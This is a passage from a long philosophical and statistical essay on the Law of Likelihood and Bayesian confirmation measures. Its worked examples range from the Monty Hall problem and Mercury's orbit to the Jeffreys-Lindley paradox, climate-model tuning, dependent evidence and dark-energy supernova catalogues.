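A later pair of examples, from David Glass and Mark McCartney, counts against the likelihood-ratio measure. The probability of one hypothesis rises from 2/3 to 76/77, and that of another from 1/10 to 19/25. The likelihood-ratio measure scores the first higher, by 38 to 28.5, while the difference and ratio measures score the second higher. Roche concludes that the likelihood-ratio measure is a poor gauge of increase in probability, on any of four ways of making that idea precise. Whether a measure should give so much weight to the last step towards certainty depends on its purpose. The examples also compare different evidence for unrelated hypotheses, which isn't necessary when choosing between two rivals on the same data.

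The ratio measure has few defenders as a general account of confirmation, partly because adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis does not reduce its support on this measure. "Someone borrowed the keys and it is raining in Peru" predicts the evidence about the car exactly as well as "someone borrowed the keys", so the measure assigns both the same support. A likelihoodist can accept this, since the two hypotheses are not rivals.

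Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, considers a Bayesian argument for part of the Law. If D is equally probable on two hypotheses, it does not change their odds. Any difference in their probabilities comes from earlier information, so D should count as supporting both equally. Only the ratio measure, of the three, has this consequence. Steel finds no compelling case for or against the principle and recommends a restricted pluralism, on which different measures suit different purposes.

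### The weak law and the Monty Hall problem

Fitelson proposed a principle that both camps might accept, the *Weak Law of Likelihood*. (*Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* uses "weak law" for something else, the qualitative part of the original Law.) On Fitelson's principle, D favours H1 over H2 if both of these hold:

P(D | H1) > P(D | H2)

P(D | not-H1) ≤ P(D | not-H2)

For D to favour H1 over H2 under the weak law of likelihood, D must be more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true, and no more probable if H1 is false than if H2 is false. If only the first condition holds, the law does not determine which hypothesis D favours.

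Fitelson brought the Monty Hall problem into this debate. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open a different door with a goat behind it, choosing at random if there are two. He opens door 3. He was certain to do this if the car is behind door 2, and had a probability of 1/2 of doing it if the car is behind door 1, so by the Law his choice favours door 2 over door 1 by 2 to 1.

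If the car was equally likely to be behind each door, the probability of door 1 stays at 1/3 and that of door 2 rises to 2/3. The weak law agrees with the Law here, because the host would open door 3 with probability 1/4 if the car were not behind door 2, and with probability 1/2 if it were not behind door 1.

Fitelson and Darren Bradley had earlier analysed the puzzle without assuming that the doors have equal priors, and the measures give different results when the priors are unequal. Suppose a stagehand's hint has led the contestant to give door 1 a prior of 0.60, door 2 0.05 and door 3 0.35.

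| After the host opens door 3 | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Difference measure | +0.26 | +0.09 |
| Ratio measure | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Likelihood-ratio measure | 4.0 | 3.2 |

By the Law, the open door still favours door 2 over door 1 by 2:1, but door 1 receives more support on the difference and likelihood-ratio measures. The weak law no longer applies, because the host's choice is now more probable if the car is not behind door 2 (0.32) than if it is not behind door 1 (0.125). All parties agree that the odds of door 1 against door 2 have fallen from 12:1 to 6:1, and that the contestant should stay with door 1. It would be odd to say that evidence which halves those odds has favoured door 1.

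Fitelson held that every Bayesian account implies the weak law. *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani 2017) shows that this is false if "Bayesian account" covers any measure that depends on the prior and posterior and increases with the posterior. One such measure mentioned in the paper multiplies the rise in probability by the prior. Suppose data with an overall probability of 0.5 raise the probability of H1 from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of H2, which is incompatible with H1, from 0.40 to 0.44. The data then have a probability of 1 if H1 is true and 0.55 if H2 is true. They have a probability of 0.44 if H1 is false and 0.47 if H2 is false, so by the weak law they favour H1. But the measure is higher for H2 (0.016) than for H1 (0.010).

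A defender of the weak law could reject any measure that scores a hypothesis higher because it was already probable. Festa and Cevolani argue that some measures that violate the law rest on appealing intuitions, and they construct a new measure that violates it. Their result at least shows that a Bayesian can deny the weak law without breaking the rules of probability.

### Support within the pair

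Chandler's *Contrastive Confirmation* (2013) compares four probabilistic accounts of what it is for evidence to support one hypothesis rather than another, and concludes that the Law of Likelihood is preferable to the alternatives. Titelbaum disagrees, calling likelihoodists' tools "fundamentally backward" because a likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while the question is what the evidence implies about the hypothesis. Sober would fall back on the Law only where objective priors are unavailable. Titelbaum compares this to trusting a magazine about distant countries after catching it in mistakes about one's own town. He thinks the Law goes wrong in a case we can check, Fitelson's ace of spades, and so sees no reason to rely on it where we cannot check it.

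The conflict remains even when we make the card hypotheses exclusive, as we did earlier. On the likelihood-ratio measure, the announcement of a spade supports the ace of spades with a score of 4.25 and "a black card other than the ace of spades" with a score of about 13, but under the Law it still favours the ace.

One of Titelbaum's own exercises suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. It asks the student to prove that, for exclusive hypotheses, the Law is equivalent to ordinary confirmation *on the assumption that H1 or H2 is true*. The proof is short. On that assumption the probability of H1 is its share of the pair's total:

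P(H1) / [P(H1) + P(H2)]

This share rises exactly when the odds of H1 against H2 rise. Observing D multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, so both rise exactly when the ratio is above 1.

In the keys example, the assumption removes the possibility that the owner mislaid the keys. The probability of borrowing then rises from 67 per cent to 98 per cent, and that of theft falls from 33 per cent to 2 per cent. All three measures must now agree with the Law, because one hypothesis gains exactly what the other loses. The conflict in the first table arose entirely because the third explanation took probability from both.

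The Law is therefore a good account of favouring for anyone who wants to know which of two hypotheses the data support, though Titelbaum is right that it cannot measure how much the data support either one by itself.

### The trick deck

Someone shuffles a pack of cards and turns over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the pack is normal and 1 if it is a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds. By the Law of Likelihood, the card favours the trick pack by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a different trick pack just as strongly, so a likelihoodist will always find strong evidence that a normal pack is not normal.

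Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for a pack of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal pack. He argued that if someone still thinks the pack is normal, the evidence was too weak to overcome their prior belief. He thought the objection came from confusing evidence with belief.

Imagine 52,000 packs, of which 52 are trick packs, one for each card. The ace of diamonds comes up in one trick pack and in 999 of the 51,948 normal ones. Drawing it raises the odds of that trick pack against a normal one 52-fold, from 1:51,948 to 1:999. But it also rules out the other 51 trick packs, so the probability that the pack is a trick of some kind stays at 1 in 1,000.

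"A trick pack of some kind" makes the ace of diamonds as probable as a normal pack does, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. Most people have this ratio in mind when they object. But to calculate it, we had to specify how common each kind of trick pack is. Those weights are prior probabilities, which a strict likelihoodist cannot use. Hypotheses with adjustable parameters need the same kind of averaging. A second card from the same pack would be a better test, since a normal pack has only one ace of diamonds.

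### Error rates and searching for a hypothesis

Mayo (2014) argues in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* that Royall's answer misses the problem. A hypothesis constructed to fit the data may be plausible, so it will not always have a low prior. She faults the test, which would have produced a well-fitting hypothesis whether or not that hypothesis was true. She compares it to the Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target round the holes and claims to be a marksman. When she put this to Royall in about 1998, he replied, as she remembers it, that he was doing statistics and didn't know about these philosophical issues.

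For hypotheses stated in advance, the likelihood ratio limits the rate of error. If H2 is true, the probability of getting data that favour H1 by k to 1 or more is at most 1/k. Each such result is at least k times as probable on H1 as on H2, and their total probability on H1 cannot exceed 1, so their total probability on H2 cannot exceed 1/k. A ratio of 20 or more in favour of a false hypothesis therefore turns up at most one time in 20. But the proof requires H1 to be the same whatever the data. If H1 is chosen after a card is drawn, and says that every card in the pack is identical to that one, a normal pack produces a misleading ratio of 52 every time.

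Mayo's example from research is a trial that finds no overall effect, after which someone looks for a subgroup of patients in which the treatment seems to have worked. Suppose there are twenty subgroups with independent results, and exactly one does well. A good result has a probability of 0.8 in a subgroup that the drug helps and 0.05 in any other. The likelihood ratio of "the drug helps the subgroup that did well" to "the drug does nothing" is 16. Another hypothesis is that the drug helps exactly one of the twenty, with each equally likely to be the one. The probability of exactly one good result is 0.377 both on that hypothesis and if the drug does nothing, so the ratio is 1.

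Likelihoods can thus reflect the search if the hypotheses and data are fully described, but this answers only part of Mayo's complaint. If the researchers had named the successful group beforehand, the likelihoods for that group would have been the same, and Mayo can suppose that its prior was the same too. A Bayesian must then say that the evidence is equally good in both cases. Mayo disagrees, because the test that followed a search had less chance of exposing a mistake. She aims to judge how well a claim has been tested, and does not offer that judgement as a guide to how probable the claim is.

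The same difference of aim appears in disagreement over when to stop collecting data. Steel imagines two experimenters who record a series of ones and zeros. One plans to stop after 100 observations, the other after 50 ones, and both end with 50 ones in 100. Under the second plan the last observation has to be a one, which halves the number of possible sequences and therefore the probability of the result. This factor is the same whatever the chance of a one, so it cancels when two hypotheses about that chance are compared. The data favour a chance of 0.5 over a chance of 0.6 by 7.7 to 1 under either plan. Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson nonetheless consider the plan highly relevant, because it affects how often the procedure leads to errors.

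*Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* extends one argument for ignoring stopping rules to evidence that is not statistical. The argument concerns rules that affect nothing except when the observations end. If an experimenter stops because of private information about the answer, the decision to stop is itself evidence.

### Favouring and belief

A common complaint about likelihoodism is that it doesn't tell people what to believe. If a positive medical test multiplies the odds of disease by 9, as in an example of Titelbaum's, a likelihoodist reports the same 9 to a patient whose prior probability of disease was 50 per cent and to one whose prior probability was 1 in 1,000. Royall insisted that it would be wrong to call the positive result evidence of health in the second case, and both sides can accept this. But the second patient also wants to know whether to worry, and that depends on the prior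 probability as well as the factor of 9.

In a comment on Mayo's article, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger says that compelling intuitions about evidence lead to the Law, but he concedes that likelihoods alone cannot provide a good rule for what to accept. That seems right, and it is a reason to combine the Law with priors instead of abandoning it. A ratio on its own is still useful to readers who have their own priors, as the factor of 100 against supersymmetry was.

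### When the choice of measure matters

The choice between the difference, ratio and likelihood-ratio measures never affects which of two exclusive hypotheses is more probable. The posterior odds are 50 to 1 for borrowing over theft, and 6 to 1 for door 1 over door 2, under any of the measures. The choice does affect how much the data are said to contribute to those odds, and sometimes which hypothesis they are said to favour.

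Even that disagreement disappears if the two hypotheses were equally probable before D. All the measures in Festa and Cevolani's broad class depend only on the prior and the posterior, and increase with the posterior. When the priors are exactly equal, every measure therefore gives more support to the hypothesis with the higher posterior, which is also the one with the higher likelihood. If the priors are only roughly equal, the measures can still disagree when the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

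Mistakes about which hypotheses a ratio compares are more serious. Suppose a doctor thinks the drug in the subgroup trial is four times as probable to do nothing as to help one of the twenty groups. If she multiplies the 1 to 4 odds that it helps by 16, the ratio for the one successful group, she will conclude that the odds are 4 to 1 that the drug works. The correct ratio for her two hypotheses is 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 that it does nothing.

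## Hypotheses with several versions or adjustable parameters

Many hypotheses have several versions. The claim that a drug helps one unknown group of patients out of twenty has twenty versions, one for each group. "A thief took the keys" covers thieves who wanted the car and thieves who wanted something else, and a physical theory may leave the strength of a force unspecified. Such a hypothesis has no definite likelihood until someone assigns a probability to each version.

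### Averaging over versions

In the keys example, the car had a probability of 0.01 of still being in the drive after a theft. Suppose that 98 per cent of people who steal car keys want the car and always take it. The other 2 per cent want the house key on the same ring, and they leave the car half the time. For a hypothesis H with two versions, A and B, that exclude each other and cover every way H could be true,

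P(D | H) = P(A | H) × P(D | A) + P(B | H) × P(D | B)

For theft this gives 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5, which is 0.01.

Someone who suspects a thief might reply that the car is no surprise, because the thief obviously wanted the house key. The car has a likelihood of 0.5 on that version and 0.25 on borrowing. But the version's prior is only 2 per cent of theft's prior of 0.2, or 0.004, so the odds for borrowing are still 50 to 1.

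Combining the likelihood of the best version with the prior of the whole hypothesis would make theft and borrowing equally probable. A Copernican makes this mistake by adding very distant stars to the theory without lowering its prior probability, and a theist makes it by adding a theodicy, an account of why God permits suffering, without asking how probable it is. The error always overstates the hypothesis's likelihood, because the correct value is an average over all its versions and cannot exceed the likelihood of the best one.

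### Adjustable parameters

If the versions differ in a quantity that can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, and p(θ | H) is H's probability distribution over θ before the data come in. Statisticians call the integral the *marginal likelihood*, and the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) describes the integral as "the model's capacity to predict data before the parameters are tuned".

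Suppose H1 predicts that some quantity is exactly 100, while H2 allows any value from 80 to 130 and treats them all as equally probable. An instrument measures the quantity with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 1 unit of the true value. The likelihoods are now probability densities, or probabilities per unit of the scale. The density under H2 is 1/50, or 0.02, for any reading well inside the range, while the density under H1 falls as the reading gets farther from 100.

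| Reading | Density on H1 | Density on H2 | Bayes factor for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 101 | 0.242 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 102 | 0.054 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 103 | 0.0044 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

A reading of 101 favours H1 by 12 to 1, even though one version of H2 fits it perfectly and H1 does not. A reading of 103 favours H2 by 4.5 to 1. A reading about 2.4 standard errors from 100 supports both hypotheses equally.

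Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, teaching material for physicists, splits such a result into two parts. The first compares the best fits and can only favour the theory with the adjustable parameter. For the reading of 101, it favours H2 by 1.65 to 1. The second, the *Ockham factor*, is roughly the range of values that the data permit divided by the range that the theory allowed beforehand. It is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Here the factor is 0.05, a twentyfold penalty for H2, so the combined result is about 12 to 1 against H2 (20 divided by 1.65).

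No one has to add this penalty separately. H2 loses because most of its probability was on readings that did not occur, so the penalty depends on how widely a parameter spreads the predictions, not on the number of parameters. If H2 had ten more parameters that did not affect the reading, averaging over them would leave its density at 0.02. Fundira and Purves found something similar when they compared theories that unify the forces of particle physics with a rival that leaves the measured strengths of the forces unexplained. Some of the unified theories had extra parameters, but these barely affected the predictions, and the comparison still favored the theories.

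Cosmologists apply the same penalty to models in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, varies over time. This penalty is separate from any higher prior that simple theories may deserve.

### When other evidence narrows the range

Suppose the remaining evidence R has already shown that the quantity lies between 98 and 103. H2 now spreads its probability over 5 units instead of 50, so its density for a reading of 101 rises to about 0.2. The Bayes factor for H1 falls from 12 to 1.2, although neither the reading nor H1's prediction has changed.

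The missing factor of 10 comes from R. H1 implied that the quantity would lie between 98 and 103, while the probability of this under H2 was only 1 in 10, so R favoured H1 by 10 to 1. The two factors still multiply to 12, as the chain rule requires.

This makes the equiprobability condition easy to misapply. A person who judges H1 and H2 equally probable given R has already counted the 10 to 1, and should conclude from the reading that H1 is 1.2 times as probable as H2. Someone who calculates the factor from H2's original range will get 12 and count R twice. Anyone using the condition therefore has to check which versions of each hypothesis the shared evidence has ruled out, as well as whether it leaves the two hypotheses equally probable.

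### The orbit of Mercury

In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) applied this method to the part of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory could not explain. They took the measurement from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. Poor put the unexplained motion at 41.6 seconds of arc per century, and Jefferys and Berger converted his uncertainty to a standard deviation of 2.0. Einstein's theory predicted 42.9 and had no adjustable parameters.

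The rival, which they called a "fudged Newtonian" theory, covered several proposals. Astronomers had suggested an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, a ring of matter round the Sun, and a slightly flattened Sun. Simon Newcomb had proposed that gravity weakens with a power of distance slightly different from 2. Each proposal had a quantity that its supporters could adjust to match the observations.

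Jefferys and Berger used a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, to represent how much unexplained motion someone should have expected on this theory before seeing the data. Newton's theory was well established, so small departures from it were more believable than large ones. A disturbance that shifted Mercury by as much as 100 seconds would also have noticeably affected Venus, the Earth and Mars.

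| | Einstein | Fudged Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Expected motion | 42.9 | 0, give or take 50 |
| Standard deviation including measurement error | 2.0 | 50.04 |
| Density at 41.6 | 0.16 | 0.0056 |

The Bayes factor is 28.6 in Einstein's favour. Comparing best fits would have favoured Newtonian theory instead, because a version adjusted to predict exactly 41.6 gives the observation a density of 0.20.

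The width of 50 is the doubtful input, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. The factor never falls below 27.76, because a narrow distribution puts 41.6 far out in its tail and a wide one spreads the probability too thinly. They also dropped the assumption of a normal curve and found that the factor is at least about 15 for any distribution that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides.

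Symmetry accounts for part of this result, because it gives half the probability to a backward motion that nobody observed. Jefferys and Berger defend it for theories in which the motion could go either way. But an extra planet inside Mercury's orbit would produce only forward motion, and without the backward half the lower limit drops to about 7.5.

These factors come from one number, and they are not overwhelming. A physicist who had thought Newton's theory 100 times as probable as Einstein's would still have favored Newton's by 3.5 to 1. Costa draws a stronger conclusion, that no permissible adjustment could save Newton's theory and that its probability collapsed. He contrasts this with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and adding an unseen planet to Newton's theory made the observations much more probable.

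Costa's conclusion is reasonable, but the motion of Mercury is not enough to support it. Nobody confirmed the reported sightings of Vulcan, Jeffreys argued in 1921 that there was too little matter near the Sun for the ring, and astronomers could have detected a Sun flattened enough to explain that motion. Such evidence ruled out the Newtonian versions one at a time, including those that best fitted Mercury's motion.

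### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

No choice of width could make the observation favor the Newtonian theory, because Einstein's prediction was so close to the observation and zero was so far from it. The width matters much more when the exact prediction misses. The reading of 103, for example, is three errors from H1's prediction of 100. The probability of a miss at least this large if H1 is true, called the *p-value*, is 0.0027, which is small enough to reject H1 by the usual standards of significance testing.

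The Bayes factor may give a different result, depending on the width of H2's range. It favours H2 by 4.5 to 1 if the range is 50 units wide, but it favours H1 by 2.2 to 1 if the range is 500 units wide and by 22 to 1 if it is 5,000.

Collecting more data can have the same effect. The average of 100 readings has an error of 0.1. If this average is again three errors from the prediction, at 100.3, the p-value is still 0.0027, but the Bayes factor with the original range of 50 now favours H1 by 2.2 to 1. With 10,000 readings and an average of 100.03, it favours H1 by 22 to 1. Such an average is improbable on H1, but even less probable on H2, which spreads its probability over the whole range.

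This conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor is the *Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*. Jeffreys described the effect in 1939 and Lindley drew attention to it in 1957. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the general rule. If the prediction misses by z errors, the Bayes factor in favour of the exact hypothesis is proportional to

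(τ / σ) × exp(−z² / 2)

where τ is the width of the rival's range and σ is the error of the final measurement. Lindley had left out τ. The statistician Maurice Bartlett quickly noticed the omission, and remarked that the range makes the answer "much more arbitrary".

Ordinary experiments can show the conflict too. In a study with 73 participants, those who took 200 milligrams of caffeine did better on a memory test than those who took a placebo, with a p-value of 0.049. Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, used an approximation that corresponds roughly to a wide prior and found that the result favoured "no effect" by 1.16 to 1. A factor that close to 1 is hardly evidence either way, but the researchers who ran the study had presented the result as evidence that caffeine helps memory.

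Lovric (2025) proves in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that, for any result significant at the 0.05 level in a standard test of an average, the Bayes factor can favour either the exact hypothesis or its rival, depending on the prior width chosen. For example, suppose H2 spreads its probability in a normal curve around 100. A reading of 102 then favours H2 by 2.2 to 1 if the curve's standard deviation is 2, but favours H1 by 1.4 to 1 if it is 10.

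Some statisticians think the paradox matters little because no exact hypothesis is quite true. Cousins answers that particle physicists often do believe an exact hypothesis, such as the absence of a new force, to a precision far beyond what they can measure.

A better defence of the Bayes factor is that changing the range changes the hypothesis. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) takes this view and describes how to recalculate the factor over a set of plausible priors. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) similarly favours reporting how the factor varies with the prior instead of giving a single number. This works well if the theory or other evidence limits the range. But a physicist who cannot say whether H2's range is 50 or 5,000 cannot tell which hypothesis the reading of 103 favours, even with a graph showing the factor for each range.

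### Using some of the data to fix the range

Reasoners who know nothing about a parameter sometimes treat every value from minus infinity to infinity as equally probable. This is an *improper* prior, since no constant density over an infinite range can add up to 1. O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, explains why it is often harmless for estimating a parameter but not for comparing hypotheses. The height of the density is an arbitrary constant. It cancels out of an estimate but multiplies the marginal likelihood, so the Bayes factor can take any value.

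One remedy is to divide the data into a training sample, y, and the rest, z. The training sample turns the vague prior into a definite distribution, and the rest of the data then compare the hypotheses. By the chain rule, with B for the Bayes factor,

B(y & z) = B(y) × B(z | y)

The last term is the *partial Bayes factor*. The arbitrary constant affects only B(y), which this method discards.

Suppose there are two readings, 101 and 100, and 101 is the training reading. If H2's range is very wide, the quantity's distribution under H2 after training is centered near 101, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the error of the second reading raises the standard deviation of H2's prediction to 1.41. The density at 100 is then 0.22 on H2 and 0.399 on H1, so the partial Bayes factor is 1.8 in favor of H1. The table also gives the figures with 100 as the training reading.

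| Training reading | Its own factor if H2's range is 50 | Partial factor for the other reading | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 12.1 | 1.82 | 22 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1.10 | 22 |

If H2's range were 500, the figures in the second and last columns would be ten times as large, but the partial factors would stay the same.

However, they depend on which reading goes into the training sample. James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed averaging over all training samples of the smallest workable size, which gives the *intrinsic Bayes factor*. O'Hagan points out that it is not obvious which kind of average to use. Here the arithmetic mean is 1.46 and the geometric mean is 1.41. O'Hagan's own *fractional Bayes factor* avoids choosing a sample by raising the likelihood of all the data to a small power, such as 1/10, and using the result as though it came from a tenth of the data.

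Training also leaves less evidence for comparing hypotheses, because data used to estimate parameters can't be used again to choose between models. *Bayesian model selection* (2021), which applies these methods to the fundamental physical constants, therefore favors the smallest possible training sample. The loss can be large, so someone with good reason to set H2's range at 50 should use the full factor of 22, not 1.8.

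A partial Bayes factor is the last term of the three-factor formula, with the training sample as the remaining evidence R. If the range is unknown, the odds given R are also unknown, so the method confines the difficulty to one term without removing it. The partial factor is still useful by itself as a measure of how well two hypotheses, once tuned, predict further data.

### Tuning and testing climate models

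Climate scientists have to decide whether data they used to tune a model can also support it. They often tune aerosol forcing, the effect on the Earth's energy balance of small particles from industry and other human sources. The particles reflect sunlight and alter clouds, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, so modellers choose the values that best reproduce past temperatures.

Many hold that temperatures used to tune a climate model cannot also count in its favour. David Randall and Richard Wood wrote in a 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that agreement with an observation "cannot be used to build confidence" in a model tuned to it. The philosopher John Worrall defends a related principle, that data used to pick out one version of an accepted theory support that version but not the general theory.

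Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reply that on the Bayesian account the same data can properly be used both to tune models and to confirm them. They compare two families of models, one in which a quantity changes in proportion to time and one in which it changes with the square of time. Each family has two adjustable numbers, each with four possible values, which makes sixteen versions. The data raise the probability of some versions within each family, which is tuning. The same likelihoods, averaged within each family and weighted by the versions' prior probabilities, also determine which family the data favour. The data can favour a family because its versions fit better on average, or because the versions that fit well were more plausible to begin with.

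The measurement example shows the same thing with one reading. Let H3 be like H2, but with a range of 200 instead of 50. After a reading of 101, both can be adjusted to a value near 101, and they then fit the reading equally well. But the reading favours H2 over H3 by 4 to 1, because H2's narrower range made it four times as probable before the adjustment. Randall and Wood's rule would be right about two models that were equally able to match any possible data.

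Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in climate research. Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann (2002) compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They varied the aerosol forcing between 0 and −3 watts per square metre, along with the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The versions that best matched past temperatures all included natural influences and had aerosol forcings between 0 and −1.5. The temperature record therefore served both to tune the forcing and to support the models with natural influences over those without. Harvey and Kaufmann used a conventional statistical test, so the Bayesian reading of their work is a reconstruction.

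Worrall's answer to such cases is that only some of the data are needed to fix the parameters, and the rest confirm the hypothesis. Steele and Werndl object that this discards information. In the example with two readings, Worrall would count the partial factor of 1.8 or 1.1, while Steele and Werndl would count the full 22. They are right if H2's range has a sound basis. If someone picked the range for convenience, most of the 22 reflects that choice, and Worrall's smaller number is safer.

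Updating on the same data twice is a real mistake that deserves the name "double-counting". Suppose a scientist uses a single reading of 101 to tune H2, and then tests the tuned H2 against H1 with that same reading. She will find that the reading favours H2 by 1.2 to 1, when it actually favours H1 by 12 to 1. Climate modellers could make this mistake without noticing if their initial range for the aerosol forcing already came from the temperature record.

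Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that under certain conditions successful prediction confirms a model more than a fit achieved by tuning does. A Bayesian can accept this in some cases. For example, if modellers tried many structures and reported only the one that worked, outsiders do not know how flexible the model was, but they can still test it with a new prediction. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, concede that some methods support parts of the common view. Their main example is cross-validation, which repeatedly tunes a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

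A more basic worry is that past temperatures may not be able to test a forecast at all. The physicist David Stainforth and his colleagues argue that the future climate will be unlike any that scientists have observed, so processes that current models leave out may become important. Steele and Werndl agree that this could make strong confidence in the forecasts unwarranted. Setting aside half of the temperature record for testing would not solve this problem, because that half also comes from the past.

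## Combining data sets that are not independent

Using one reading both to tune a model and to test it counts the same evidence twice. A similar mistake is easy to make when combining evidence from several sources, because sources that look separate may share an origin. If they do, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer, since multiplication is valid only for evidence that is independent under each hypothesis.

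### Two witnesses

Two witnesses report that they saw a suspect near a shop on the night of a burglary. Each would report this with probability 0.5 if the suspect was there (H1) and 0.1 if he was not (H2), so a single report favours H1 by 5 to 1. If the reports are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of both is 0.25 on H1 and 0.01 on H2, and together they favour H1 by 25 to 1. But if the second witness repeats whatever the first one says, the second report adds nothing and the ratio is still 5 to 1.

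Usually nobody is sure whether one witness copied the other. Let c be the probability of copying, and assume that it is the same on both hypotheses. If p is the probability of a single report on hypothesis H, then

P(both report | H) = p × [c + (1 − c) × p]

| Probability of copying | Both report, on H1 | Both report, on H2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.019 | 14.5 |
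| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.055 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

When the probability of copying is one half, the ratio is much closer to 5 than to 25, because independent witnesses rarely make the same false report. If the suspect was not there, two matching reports result from copying ten times out of eleven.

Adding witnesses does not solve the problem. Suppose ten people report seeing the suspect, and there is a one in ten chance that nine of them are repeating the first. Multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 5 gives almost 10 million, but the correct ratio is about 5.1. Ten independent reports would be very unlikely even if the suspect was there, so copying is by far the better explanation of the agreement, and copied reports add no evidence to the first.

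Witnesses who have never met can also be dependent. If both saw the street in the same bad light, they may make the same mistake. Two instruments with the same faulty calibration may also make the same error. Dependence can also strengthen evidence, as it did with the two coins under the cups. In either case, the calculation has to use the probability of all the items together.

### Constant or changing dark energy

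Cosmologists face this problem in a dispute about dark energy. In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, attributes this to a cosmological constant, written Λ, a form of dark energy whose density never changes. (CDM stands for cold dark matter.) The rival hypothesis is that the density changes with time. Its usual version describes dark energy by w, which is its pressure divided by its density, and lets w vary:

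w = w0 + wa × (1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its size today, so w0 is the present value of w, and wa determines how different w was in the past. A constant density requires w0 = −1 and wa = 0, while the hypothesis of an evolving density allows a range of values for both.

The evidence comes from galaxies, the cosmic microwave background and supernovae. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs a particular distance apart. The apparent size of this distance at different times shows how the universe has expanded, and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has measured that apparent size more precisely than any earlier survey. The Planck satellite mapped the microwave background, which is light left over from the hot early universe and carries an imprint of the same sound waves. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars whose peak brightness,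 after some corrections, is nearly the same, so astronomers can work out their distances from how faint they look.

### Supernova catalogues that overlap

The dispute involves three supernova catalogues, one of them in two versions. The figure for Union3 comes from *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (2025), and the other figures come from papers by the supernova teams.

| Catalogue | Supernovae | Origin |
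|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 1,550 | 17 sources |
| Union3 | 2,087 | 24 data sets |
| DES-SN5YR | 1,829 | 1,635 from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), 194 nearby ones from other surveys |
| DES-Dovekie | 1,820 | A recalibration of DES-SN5YR |

These catalogues share many supernovae. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supernovae Unite* that Union3 uses most of the supernovae in Pantheon+. Pantheon+ also includes 145 of the DES supernovae and draws on all the surveys that supplied the nearby supernovae in DES-SN5YR. The two DES versions have 1,718 supernovae in common.

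Multiplying the Bayes factors from Pantheon+ and Union3 would count most of the supernovae in Pantheon+ twice, because Union3 also includes them. Multiplying results that already combine each catalogue with DESI and the microwave background would be even worse, because it would also count the DESI and microwave background data once for every catalogue.

Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ with the DES supernovae into a single catalogue called Unite. They kept only one version of each of the 145 shared DES supernovae. More than one survey had observed some of the others, so they included the correlation between these repeated measurements in the likelihood. They also chose a version of DES's measurement of the distance between galaxies that leaves out the region of sky DESI had covered, although this raises the uncertainty from 2 to 3 per cent.

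Removing duplicates does not make the remaining supernovae independent. Two supernovae seen through the same telescope share any error in its calibration, and all of them depend on the same model of how such explosions brighten and fade. According to Camilleri and colleagues, about half of the uncertainty in each modern catalogue comes from systematic errors of this kind. Observing more supernovae in the same way does little to reduce these errors.

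### What the combined data favour

In 2025 the DESI team reported that its second data release, combined with the Planck data and the DES-SN5YR supernovae, preferred evolving dark energy at 4.2σ. This frequentist result means that if dark energy were constant, the evolving model would improve the fit this much by chance about once in 36,000 trials. Without the supernovae the preference was 3.1σ, or about once in 500 trials.

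In *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) calculated Bayes factors for the same data and reached a very different conclusion. They report the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, ln B, which is positive when the data favour evolving dark energy. A value of x means odds of e^x to 1 if the two hypotheses started out equally probable, as the table assumes.

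| Data | ln B | Odds | DESI team's significance for evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | −1.47 | 4.3 to 1 for constant | 1.7σ |
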